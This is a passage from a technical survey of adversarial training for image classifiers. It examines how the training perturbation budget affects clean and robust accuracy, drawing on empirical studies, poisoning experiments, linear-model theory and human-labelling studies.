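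Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.6 on the altered one. Plain adversarial training uses only the 0.6, for a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51. In TRADES, the first term is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31, so at β = 3 the total is 1.04. A model that cannot resist the attack any better can still lower this loss by becoming less confident on the unaltered image. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on both images, the divergence is zero and the total is 0.51. This change lowers the loss whenever β is above about 1.3. On images that the model only just classifies correctly, the drop in confidence can cause clean errors.

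A larger ε lets the attack search a larger region, and a larger β increases the penalty on whatever change it finds. In *ExGrad* (2026), raising β alone from 3 to 9 lowers clean accuracy from 84.94% to 82.40% and raises accuracy against twenty-step PGD from 50.23% to 53.12%.

Using only the standard images, plain training at 9.6/255 reaches 51.81%, almost matching TRADES at 8/255 (51.91%). It is 0.7 points behind when both also use the extra images. Gowal and colleagues add that TRADES does not benefit from larger budgets in the same way, possibly because it already balances robustness against clean accuracy.

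Their figures only partly support this. Without extra images, TRADES gained 0.9 points at 8.8/255 and 0.6 at 9.6/255, much like plain training. With extra images, it lost 0.2 and 0.8 points of robust accuracy at those budgets, and 1.5 and 2.6 points of clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues call the results inconsistent, which is a fairer description than "no gain".

The effects of ε and β may overlap. A larger ε lets the attack change the prediction more, so the penalty grows even if β stays the same. If β was already about right, raising ε makes the penalty too strong. Lowering β while raising ε would test this, but the experiment varied only ε. Another result from the same study suggests that the larger budget itself contributed little to the gain without extra images. TRADES reached 52.76% at the ordinary 8/255 when the attack maximised the classification loss instead of the divergence,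 almost the same as its 52.80% at 8.8/255.

### Doubling the budget

Much larger increases in the training budget stop helping. Ding and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and at 16/255. Raising the budget to 16/255 changed robust accuracy at 8/255 from 46.47% to 46.09% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.14% to 68.86%. The network trained at 16/255 is worse on both measures, so if attacks never exceed 8/255, it would be less accurate on any mix of attacked and unaltered inputs.

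By the same figures, about 46% of test images have margins above 8/255 at both training budgets. Doubling the budget lowers the share that the network classifies correctly but with a smaller margin from 38.7% to 22.8%, and raises the share that it gets wrong without any attack from 14.9% to 31.1%. On balance, the doubled budget turned correct answers with small margins into errors instead of raising their margins above 8/255.

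Ding and colleagues' theory offers a partial explanation. When a training example's margin is larger than ε, adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin, so the margin must eventually grow. When the margin is smaller than ε, training raises only an upper bound, which can rise without the margin growing. Doubling ε moves many examples into the second case. At ε = 24/255, training from scratch fails altogether, which is one reason to use budget ramps.

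Hou and Liu's grid shows a similar pattern at smaller budgets. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training at twice the test budget changed robust accuracy under PGD by at most one percentage point and always lowered clean accuracy.

The harm from training at a large budget can also depend on the training method. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) compares two defences for agents that play the Atari game RoadRunner, each trained at 3/255 and 5/255. At these larger budgets, RADIAL-DQN played markedly worse without an attack, while CAR-DQN did better both with and without one. These are game scores from reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence about the best budget for an image classifier.

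### Poisoned training data

The case for a larger budget is stronger when someone has tampered with the training images. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who can change every training image by up to ε before training starts but must leave the labels correct. The attacker wants the trained model to fail under ordinary attacks at test time, also of size ε. They call this a stability attack.

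Their argument starts from a simple data model in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature has an average equal to the label, and many weak features have averages of η times the label, where η is small. For example, η could be 0.1, with 300 weak features, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every feature, and a test attack that can shift each feature by ε = 0.2.

The best classifier for unaltered data weights each feature by its average, so it uses the weak features too. For an input labelled +1, its score averages 1 + 300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4, and a positive score means a correct answer. The attack lowers the strong feature's average from 1 to 0.8 and each weak feature's average from 0.1 to −0.1. The average score falls to 0.8 − 3 = −2.2, and the classifier is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right about 99.9% of the time.

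Adversarial training should find that second classifier. The signal left in each feature after the training attack is the distance of the feature's average from zero, minus the training budget. If no signal is left, the model does best to ignore the feature.

| Training data | Training budget | Strong signal left | Weak signal left | Weak features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Used |
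| Unaltered | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | Ignored |
| Shifted away from the label | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | Ignored |
| Shifted towards the label | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Used |
| Shifted towards the label | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | Ignored |

The harmful change makes the training data look easier. If the attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 towards its label, the average of each weak feature rises to 0.3 and that of the strong feature to 1.2. Training at 0.2 then subtracts exactly what the attacker added. The fourth row is therefore identical to the first, and training produces the same fragile classifier that ordinary training would have. To cancel the weak features, the training budget must reach ε + η, here 0.3. At any smaller budget, the model still relies on all of them.

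For other kinds of data, Tao and colleagues prove that training at 2ε is enough. Suppose an attacker changes a pixel from 100 to 108 and the test budget is 8. The model needs to withstand values from 92 to 108. Training at 8 around the poisoned value covers only 100 to 116, but training at 16 covers 92 to 124, which includes the whole range. In general, the ball of radius 2ε around the poisoned image contains the ball of radius ε around the original, so keeping the worst loss low in the larger ball also keeps it low in the smaller one.

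The theorem does not show that 2ε is necessary. It is also useful only if training can reach a low loss at 2ε, and Ding and colleagues' results at 16/255 suggest that this is difficult.

To test the idea on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues trained a slightly robust network with a budget of 2/255. They then changed every training image by up to 8/255 to lower this network's loss, and trained a ResNet-18 on the changed images. Accuracies are again in per cent.

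| Training images | Method and training budget | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | Plain, 8/255 | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| Poisoned | Plain, 8/255 | 88.07 | 35.44 |
| Poisoned | Plain, 14/255 | 80.00 | 48.63 |
| Poisoned | TRADES, 12/255 | 79.63 | 47.83 |
| Poisoned | MART, 14/255 | 77.29 | 47.67 |

At the usual budget, the poison lowers robust accuracy by 11.6 points and raises clean accuracy by 5.9 points, because the features it strengthens predict the label. Someone who checked only clean accuracy would mistake the poisoned images for better data.

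Among training budgets from 8 to 16/255, the best were 14/255 for plain training and MART and 12/255 for TRADES, or 1.75 and 1.5 times the attacker's budget. TRADES did best with the smallest increase, as one would expect if its penalty already provides some of the benefit of a larger budget. At 14/255, plain training on the poisoned images recovered all the lost robustness and produced a network slightly more robust than the one trained on unaltered images at 8/255. These two networks differ in budget as well as in data, so the result does not mean the poison helped. Other remedies at 8/255 recovered less robustness, and the best of them, blurring the images, reached 40.07%.

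This matters less when the attacker controls less of the data. Under twenty-step PGD, robust accuracy was 37.6% when every image was poisoned, 43.7% when a fifth were clean and 50.6% when four fifths were clean, the same as with no poison. The type of poison matters too. Four earlier methods, designed to lower clean accuracy, left robust accuracy under AutoAttack between 44.8% and 47.3% at the usual budget. The case for training at 1.5 to 1.75 times ε therefore applies when the trainer has reason to suspect widespread tampering of the kind Tao and colleagues study. They also acknowledge that the larger budget lowers clean accuracy and that finding the right one takes many training runs.

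### The claim that margins are already too large

A larger budget makes sense if margins are too small. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that ordinary adversarial training already increases the margin along certain adversarial directions by more than robustness requires, which lowers clean accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same excess and treats it as a partial cause of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

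Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled examples to the training data. An ordinary, non-robust network, trained beforehand, supplies the labels for these helper examples. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness*, the method also adds a term to the TRADES penalty. Training on the helper examples presumably assigns some of the space around an image to another class, which stops the image's own class from spreading too far in that direction.

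*Helper-based Adversarial Training*, the page that accompanies Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's code, lists 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Those are 2.7 and 2.1 points higher than Tao and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered images, but the two teams trained their networks differently.

The comparison is more direct for WideResNet-28-10 with extra images, because there HAT builds on the recipe of Gowal and colleagues. HAT reaches 91.30% clean and 62.50% robust accuracy, against 89.48% and 62.80% for the original recipe. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli attribute a shortfall of 0.3 to 0.5 points in robustness to their use of a different set of extra images. If they are right, HAT raises clean accuracy by 1.8 points without reducing robustness.

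This result is compatible with the small gains from training at 8.8 or 9.6/255. A network can have more margin than it needs around some images, or in some directions, and too little elsewhere. Raising ε for every example increases the margin in both cases, which may be why the extra robustness is so small and clean accuracy eventually falls so far. HAT's gain in clean accuracy suggests that the margin's placement matters as well as its size. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli also list a ResNet-18 at 12/255, with 79.30% clean and 33.47% robust accuracy. That budget appears to apply to both training and testing, so this result does not show whether training HAT with a larger budget would improve its robustness at 8/255.

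## The best training budget in models that can be solved exactly

In most of the experiments so far, the best training budget was equal to the test budget or slightly larger. The reason is hard to identify in deep networks, because the data, the network and the imperfect attack all affect the result at once. In a linear model with data from a known distribution, the worst attack has an exact formula, and mathematicians can calculate the trained model's error. These calculations show that the best training budget can be zero, equal to the test budget, or above it, depending on the kind of attack and the number of training examples.

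### Clean error and susceptibility

A model can fail on an attacked input because it was wrong already or because the attack changes its prediction. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, use this to bound the robust error, which is one minus the robust accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Err}(\varepsilon_{\text{test}})\;\le\;\mathrm{Err}(0)+\mathrm{Susc}(\varepsilon_{\text{test}})$$

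Err(0) is the clean error. The susceptibility, Susc, is the share of inputs whose predicted class the attack can change, whether or not the original prediction was right.

With the ten grey levels from the first section, a threshold of 100 and a test budget of 8, the model misclassifies only the dark point at 105, so the clean error is 10%. The attack can change the prediction for the points at 95, 98, 103, 105 and 106, so the susceptibility is 50%. The sum of the two is 60%, but the robust error is only 50%, because the sum counts the point at 105 twice. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) avoids this double counting by replacing susceptibility with the boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly until the attack changes the prediction. The boundary error here is 40%, and adding the clean error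 gives exactly 50%. The sum of clean error and susceptibility is still an upper bound on the robust error, and it is at most twice as large, because neither term can exceed the robust error.

A model that gives every input the same label has zero susceptibility, but in a balanced two-class problem it is wrong half the time. A larger training budget can make a model less sensitive to its input, which helps only if the boundary error falls by more than the clean error rises. When Ding and colleagues doubled the training budget to 16/255, the two changes almost cancelled out.

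### A model in which adversarial training always hurts

Clarysse and colleagues found a case where the balance is much worse. Their data has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and d features. The first feature is exactly r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The remaining d − 1 features are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker can change only the first feature, by at most ε_test, which is smaller than r/2. A classifier that used only the sign of the first feature would therefore be correct on every example, with or without an attack.

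The trainer has n examples, fewer than d − 1, so the noise features also separate the two training classes perfectly by chance. Some direction in the noise puts every example on the correct side of a boundary and at least γ away from it. Clarysse and colleagues show that γ is close to σ√((d − 1)/n), so the accidental separation is wider when there are fewer examples.

Suppose the classifier gives weight a to the signal and weight b to this noise direction, with a² + b² = 1. Gradient descent on the usual logistic loss, if it runs for long enough, approaches the classifier that keeps the nearest training example as far from the boundary as possible. In adversarial training, the attack first shrinks the signal from r/2 to r/2 − ε_train but leaves the noise alone. The distance to maximise is then

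$$a\left(\frac r2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}\right)+b\,\gamma$$

and the best weights are in the ratio a : b = (r/2 − ε_train) : γ. A larger training budget therefore moves weight away from the only useful feature.

On a new input, the noise direction has no connection with the label. It adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation bσ to the score, while the signal left after the test attack contributes a(r/2 − ε_test). The classifier is wrong when the noise outweighs the signal, which happens with probability

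$$\mathrm{Err}(\varepsilon_{\text{test}})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{a\,(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{b\,\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}{\varphi}\right),\qquad \varphi=\frac{\sigma\gamma}{r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}}}$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Since φ does not depend on ε_train, raising the training budget always raises the error, up to 50% as ε_train approaches r/2. This holds for every test budget below r/2, including zero. The best training budget in this model is zero, for clean and robust accuracy alike.

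For example, let r = 12, σ = 1, d = 1000, n = 50 and ε_test = 4.5. Then γ is about √(999/50) = 4.47, and φ is 4.47/1.5 = 2.98.

| Training budget | Weight on signal | Weight on noise | Clean error | Robust error at 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | under 0.01% | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | under 0.01% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.83 | under 0.01% | 15.7% |
| 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 2.2% | 30.7% |

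Training at the matched budget makes the robust error 14 times as large. The exact figures depend on which 50 examples the trainer draws. The bounds of Clarysse and colleagues put γ between about 3.1 and 5.9 with 95% probability. The error rises from 0.2% to 23% at the lower value and from 6.2% to 35% at the upper value.

In this example, susceptibility rises too, from 2.2% to 30.7%. The attack moves the classifier's score less when the signal has less weight, but the scores themselves also shrink relative to the noise, and more of them end up close to the boundary. The trade between clean error and susceptibility appears when the classes are closer together. With r = 6 and a test budget of 2.5, which Clarysse and colleagues also simulated, the formulas give:

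| Training budget | Clean error | Susceptibility | Robust error at 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 9% | 40% | 41% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 46% |
| 2.5 | 37% | 21% | 48% |

At the matched budget, susceptibility is 16 points lower than with ordinary training, because the classifier largely ignores the feature under attack. But ignoring that feature raises clean error by 35 points, and robust error is 11 points higher than with ordinary training.

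### How far the result extends

The theorem applies only when there are fewer training examples than features. Adding training examples weakens the noise pattern, so adversarial training does less harm. In the first example, with 200 training examples instead of 50, the same approximation gives a robust error of about 16% at the matched budget. With very few training examples, the gap between adversarial and ordinary training also narrows, because ordinary training fails to find the signal too.

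The attack must also concentrate on the signal. Clarysse and colleagues call such an attack directed. They extend the theorem to small attacks under the ℓ1 norm, which limits the total size of the changes to all features. The strongest ℓ1 attack on a linear classifier puts its whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, which in their model is the signal.

Their experiments suggest that something similar can happen in neural networks. One experiment used photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. The attacker could brighten or darken the bird, but not the background, by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on 20 of these images, and stopped each run at its lowest robust error on held-out images. The average robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training at the matched budget and 29.1% after ordinary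 training. Adversarial training did better than ordinary training only with more than about 200 images.

The same reversal appeared on subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker could place a black square of 2 × 2 pixels anywhere in the image. On small subsets, searching more thoroughly for the worst position for the square during training raised the robust error. This fits the theory, since a better search hides more of the object the network is supposed to learn from.

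The standard benchmarks differ from the theorem's setting in both dataset size and type of attack. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel instead of concentrating on a few. I take the theorem as a warning about small datasets and attacks that hide the object, but as a weak argument for a smaller ε_train at 8/255.

### Attacks that can change every feature

In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) analyse a linear model under ℓ∞ attacks. In their main numerical example, the two classes are Gaussian, centred on θ* and −θ*, where θ* has length 1. The signal is spread across all d features, so each feature's average has size about 1/√d. They therefore let the attacker change each feature by up to ε/√d. They calculate the error in the limit where the numbers of examples and features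 both grow, with the ratio δ of examples to features fixed.

For a classifier with weights θ, the worst attack moves every feature against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε‖θ‖₁/√d, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With noise of standard deviation 1, the robust error is

$$\mathrm{Err}(\varepsilon_{\text{test}})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\langle\theta,\theta^{*}\rangle-\varepsilon_{\text{test}}\|\theta\|_1/\sqrt d}{\|\theta\|_2}\right)$$

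where ⟨θ, θ*⟩ is large when the weights line up with the true signal. Adversarial training subtracts the same kind of term, with ε_train in place of ε_test, from the score of every training example. This is the important difference from the model of Clarysse and colleagues. There, the training attack penalised only the weight on the signal. Here it penalises all weights, including those that merely fit noise.

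With unlimited data, the formula implies that the best ε_train is exactly ε_test. Among weight vectors of the same length, the one with the lowest training loss also has the lowest robust error at ε_train, so training with ε_train equal to ε_test minimises the robust error at ε_test. The resulting classifier ignores every feature whose average is smaller than the attacker's change, and lowers the weights of the rest.

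The next table shows the errors for unlimited data and a test budget of 0.5. The feature averages are drawn from a normal distribution, as in the examples of Taheri and colleagues, so an attack at 0.5 can cancel about 38% of the features.

| Training budget | Clean error | Robust error at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15.9% | 27.4% |
| 0.5 | 17.0% | 25.9% |
| 0.9 | 19.8% | 26.8% |

Matching improves on ordinary training by only 1.5 points, and even a budget of 0.9 is less than a point worse than the optimum. The clean error is more sensitive, rising by 2.8 points between the last two rows.

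Taheri and colleagues calculated the robust error at test budgets of 0.5 and 0.9 for several ratios of examples to features. The best training budget was typically larger than the test budget, and it was larger still when there were fewer examples per feature. Simulations with 200 features closely matched the theory.

A likely reason is that, with few examples, some features appear to predict the label purely by chance. A penalty matched to the attacker's budget would leave some of the weights on these features in place, and a larger penalty would remove more of them. Gowal and colleagues also found that training slightly above 8/255 helped less with more data.

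The training budget's effect on clean error also depends on the amount of data. When examples are very scarce, the budget makes almost no difference. With somewhat more data, training with a small budget can reduce the clean error, presumably again because the penalty suppresses noise. With plenty of data, adversarial training raises the clean error, as in the table.

An ℓ2 attack lowers the score by ε‖θ‖₂, which depends on the length of the weight vector but not on its direction. With unlimited data, the training budget therefore does not affect the direction that training finds, and only the direction matters for the predictions. Taheri and colleagues prove that, in this limit, every training budget from 0 to 1 reaches the lowest possible robust error for any test budget from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance from the centre of each class to the boundary.

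### Regularisation changes the best budget

Adversarial training in these linear models acts partly as a penalty on the weights, so its effects can overlap with those of ordinary regularisation. In their numerical examples, Taheri and colleagues fixed the ridge penalty, which penalises the squared length of the weights, at only 0.0001. This left the training budget as almost the only way to suppress noise. Part of the advantage of a larger ε_train may therefore come from the weak ridge penalty, and a trainer who also tuned that penalty might prefer a smaller budget.

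Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) show how much the choice of penalty can matter. They generate labels from a linear rule, use the same ε in training and testing, and tune the strength of each penalty for the lowest error. Under ℓ∞ attacks, an ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, beats the ridge penalty when the budget is large and examples are scarce. That sum also determines how far an ℓ∞ attack can lower the score. As the number of examples per feature approaches zero, the boundary error approaches zero with the ℓ1 penalty, but not with the other penalties they compare.

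They also varied the power p in a penalty of the form Σ|θⱼ|ᵖ, with as many examples as features. Without an attack, the ridge penalty (p = 2) was best, and as ε grew, the best power fell smoothly towards 1. Their bound on the gap between robust training and test error follows a similar pattern, with attacks adding a term proportional to ε and to the largest ‖θ‖₁ that the penalty allows. They always used the same budget for training and testing, so these results do not locate the best ε_train. However, the results show that the best regularisation changes with the budget, so a comparison of training budgets at one fixed penalty may favour some budgets over others.

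In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) tune the training budget and the ridge penalty together using the theoretical formula for the error, which avoids the randomness of individual training runs. After tuning, the errors fall steadily as the number of examples per feature grows.

They mainly study which attacks should count. A linear rule with weights w* gives each input a true score, and they call an attack consistent only if it leaves that score unchanged, so the attacker must move at right angles to w*. This excludes every directed attack in the model of Clarysse and colleagues, where the attack changes the true score but never by enough to change the true label.

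A consistent attack can exploit only the part of the trained weights that points away from w*. When the labels contain no noise, its effect is the same as that of an unrestricted attack with a smaller budget:

$$E_{\text{consistent}}(\varepsilon)=E_{\text{robust}}(\rho\,\varepsilon),\qquad 0\le\rho\le1$$

For ℓ2 attacks, ρ is the sine of the angle between the trained weights and w*. If the angle is 30 degrees, ρ is 0.5, and a consistent attack with a budget of 1 does only as much damage as an unrestricted one with a budget of 0.5. As the trained weights approach w*, the angle shrinks and so does the effective budget. Setting ε_train equal to ε_test can therefore mean training against a stronger attack than the one the defender cares about. The size of the difference depends on the trained model, which depends on ε_train.

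### When no method is best at both

A perfect classifier existed in the first model, so the harm came from the algorithm's failure to find it. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that a better algorithm cannot always remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. The paper studies minimax rates, which describe how quickly the error of the best possible method falls with the number of examples n, on the hardest distribution in a given class. The classifiers need not be linear, and the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to r (here the attack's budget, no longer the separation between classes).

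They measure excess error, the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds the lowest achievable error on unaltered inputs. Like the robust error, the excess error under attack splits into a clean part and a susceptible part. It is at least half the sum of these parts and at most the full sum.

The conflict comes from small regions where the more likely label switches and then switches back. Suppose such a region has width h. A classifier that ignores it has additional clean error of order h^(β+1), where β measures how smoothly the label probabilities vary. A classifier that follows the region gets those inputs right but adds a boundary, and inputs within r of that boundary become susceptible, which adds error of order r under attack. Under attack, it is therefore better to ignore regions narrower than about r^(1/(β+1)), even if there is enough data to detect them.

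Zhang and colleagues give an example with one feature, β = 1 and an attack radius of r = n^(−1/2), which is 0.001 for a million examples. They also set α = 1/2, where α describes how rare it is for the two labels to be almost equally likely. Their classifier fits simple curves within windows, and wider windows smooth away more detail. The rates below ignore constant factors.

| Classifier | Window width | Clean excess error | Excess error under attack |
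| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal on unaltered inputs | n^(−1/3) = 0.010 | n^(−1/2) = 0.0010 | n^(−1/3) = 0.0100 |
| Optimal under attack | n^(−1/4) = 0.032 | n^(−3/8) = 0.0056 | n^(−3/8) = 0.0056 |

The classifier that is optimal under attack uses windows about three times as wide as those of the classifier that is optimal on unaltered inputs. Under attack, the second classifier's excess error is larger by a factor of n^(1/24), where n is the number of examples. This factor grows without limit but is only about 1.8 at a million examples.

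The theorem requires β to be at most 1 in the least smooth direction, and α times that β to be below 1. The attack radius must also shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. In the example, it must stay well above n^(−2/3), which is 0.0001 for a million examples. If the radius is much smaller than that, one classifier can achieve the best rate in both respects.

Zhang and colleagues tune the window width, not a training budget, so their result does not give a best ε_train. It does imply that no ε_train can achieve both optimal rates across the whole class of distributions, because no method can. The conflict may be mild on a particular distribution. In one of their simulations with 400 examples, choosing the window by held-out error under attack, rather than without an attack, gave much lower susceptibility, and clean excess error rose only modestly at the larger attack radii.

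They also prove a general guarantee for this way of choosing. Suppose a trainer picks, from N candidate classifiers, the one with the lowest robust error at the test budget on separate held-out examples. The chosen classifier's expected excess error under attack is at most twice that of the best candidate, plus a term that shrinks as the held-out set grows and increases only slowly with N. The candidates can be any classifiers, including networks trained at different budgets. However, the theorem assumes that the trainer can compute the worst attack on every held-out example. For a deep network, PGD and AutoAttack find only some of the failures, so the selection could favour a training budget that makes failures harder to find instead of rarer.

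## Budgets large enough to reach another class

When Ding and colleagues doubled the training budget to 16/255, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 16 points. One possible reason is that a ball of that size around a training image contains images that really do belong to another class. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman made this case in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, and they think it applies to some images even at 8/255. Their argument has three steps:

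1. Within ε of some training images lie images of another class.
2. Adversarial training asks the model to give every image in the ball the label of the training image at its centre.
3. A model that does so must misclassify the images of the other class.

Balaji and colleagues give the example of a bird from the CIFAR-10 training set. The ball of radius 8/255 around it contains images that look like deer, although none of them is in the training set. A model that labels the whole ball "bird" misclassifies the deer-like images. The budget around a clear picture of a deer could be well above 8/255 without a conflict. They conclude that a uniform budget sets constraints no accurate model can meet, and that each image needs its own budget. They judged by eye which altered images had changed class.

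### Distances between the images in a dataset

Measurements of standard datasets seem to contradict the first step. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports the smallest ℓ∞ distances found between images with different labels. The table gives these distances on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet classes.

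| Dataset | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image | Budget in their experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The first SVHN distance leaves out three of the 73,257 training images because two are duplicates with conflicting labels and one is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions.

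Two balls of radius ε overlap only if their centres are at most 2ε apart, and every distance in the table is larger than that. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images of different classes is 0.212, or about 54/255, so the balls around them stay apart until the budget reaches about 27/255. Overlap therefore can't explain the loss of clean accuracy at 16/255.

Yang and colleagues also prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every attack smaller than r. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. After an alteration smaller than r, an image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class. They conclude that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data. Li and Li (2024) also rely on the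 measurement in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, where they assume a budget much smaller than the distance between classes.

On their training images, networks come close to meeting the constraints. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 withstood ten-step PGD on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Most of the difficulty there was in generalising to new images.

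### Images that no dataset contains

The measurements and the bird example are compatible because the measurements only cover deer images in the dataset, and other possible deer images can be closer. At 8/255, a pixel value in the middle of the scale can take 17 values, so the ball around a CIFAR-10 image holds up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780, while the whole dataset has 60,000. Two separate photographs also nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel value, which is enough to make their ℓ∞ distance large.

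Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns every image the distribution can produce, while they measured only the images in the datasets. They reply that any close pairs that exist are too rare to appear in the test sets. This is a good defence of the claim that high accuracy on these test sets is possible, but it does not show that the ball around the bird contains only birds.

Settling that requires human judgement. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the smallest class-changing perturbation of an image x with label y as

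$$\varepsilon^{*}(x)=\min\|\Delta\|\quad\text{such that people assign } x+\Delta \text{ to a class other than } y$$

The human counterpart of the margin, ε*(x), is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people assign the image x to another class. The first step of the infeasibility argument holds for an image exactly when ε*(x) is at most ε. If a model keeps the label y on an altered image that people assign to another class, that image is an invariance-based adversarial example. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes this failure. In an ordinary adversarial example, the model changes its answer even though people still assign the image to its original class.

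Tramèr and colleagues ran their test on MNIST. For each digit, a program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the budget. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.3, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Most handmade alterations succeeded at 0.4 even though, in Yang and colleagues' measurements, no MNIST test image is within 0.8 of a training image of another digit.

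Models trained for robustness did badly on these images. One network was proven to give at least 87% of test images their original, correct label under any alteration up to 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is no longer right for many of these images. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that the larger the training budget, the less often a network agreed with people on the altered digits. Even training at budgets below 0.1 led to less agreement than no adversarial training.

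Networks trained without adversarial training also make such errors. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) changed a picture of a goose step by step until it looked like a picture of a terrier, avoiding directions that would change the network's confidence. An ordinary ResNet-50 still labelled the final image a goose with very high confidence. The same method worked on an adversarially trained network. They did not limit the total change to a small budget, so the result doesn't show how close to the original picture such errors begin.

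### Does the conflict lower clean accuracy?

The provably robust MNIST network shows a gap in the third step. A model can misclassify images of another class that lie near its training examples and still score well on the test set, because the test set contains no such images. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such models rely on features that predict the label in the dataset but do not define the class. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, and small alterations to an image barely change that number.

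The same reasoning applies to CIFAR-10, where the closest test and training images with different labels are 0.220 apart, or about 56/255. No deer in the test set therefore lies inside the bird's ball at 8/255, or even at 16/255, so the test set contains none of the nearby deer that Balaji and colleagues expect the model to misclassify when they "come along at test time". The conflict could still lower measured clean accuracy indirectly, because a network that learns to ignore deer-like features around one bird may also ignore them in ordinary photographs of deer. This is plausible, but neither the bird example nor the distances shows that it happens.

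### How often people change their answer

The most direct evidence for photographs at 8/255 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They showed three members of their team and GPT-4 the altered versions of the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, well below their accuracy on the originals.

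The team classed 727 of these images as invalid, meaning that the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In about 280 of them (39%, or 2.8% of the test set), most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, often because the picture now clearly showed another class. In the other invalid images, no object was clear.

By this count, the first step of the argument holds at 8/255 for only a small minority of images. The count is rough because it relies on three raters from one team, and because AutoAttack is designed to fool a network and may have missed alterations that would have changed a person's answer. Bartoldson and colleagues also show an image of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after the ten-step PGD attack used in training. Training on that image with the label "horse" is a mild form of the conflict that Balaji and colleagues describe.

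People notice that an image has been altered much more often than they change the class they assign to it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers recognised most altered images as altered at budgets of 4/255 and above, and over 80% of them at 8/255. Perturbations of 8/255 are therefore visible, but they usually don't change the class.

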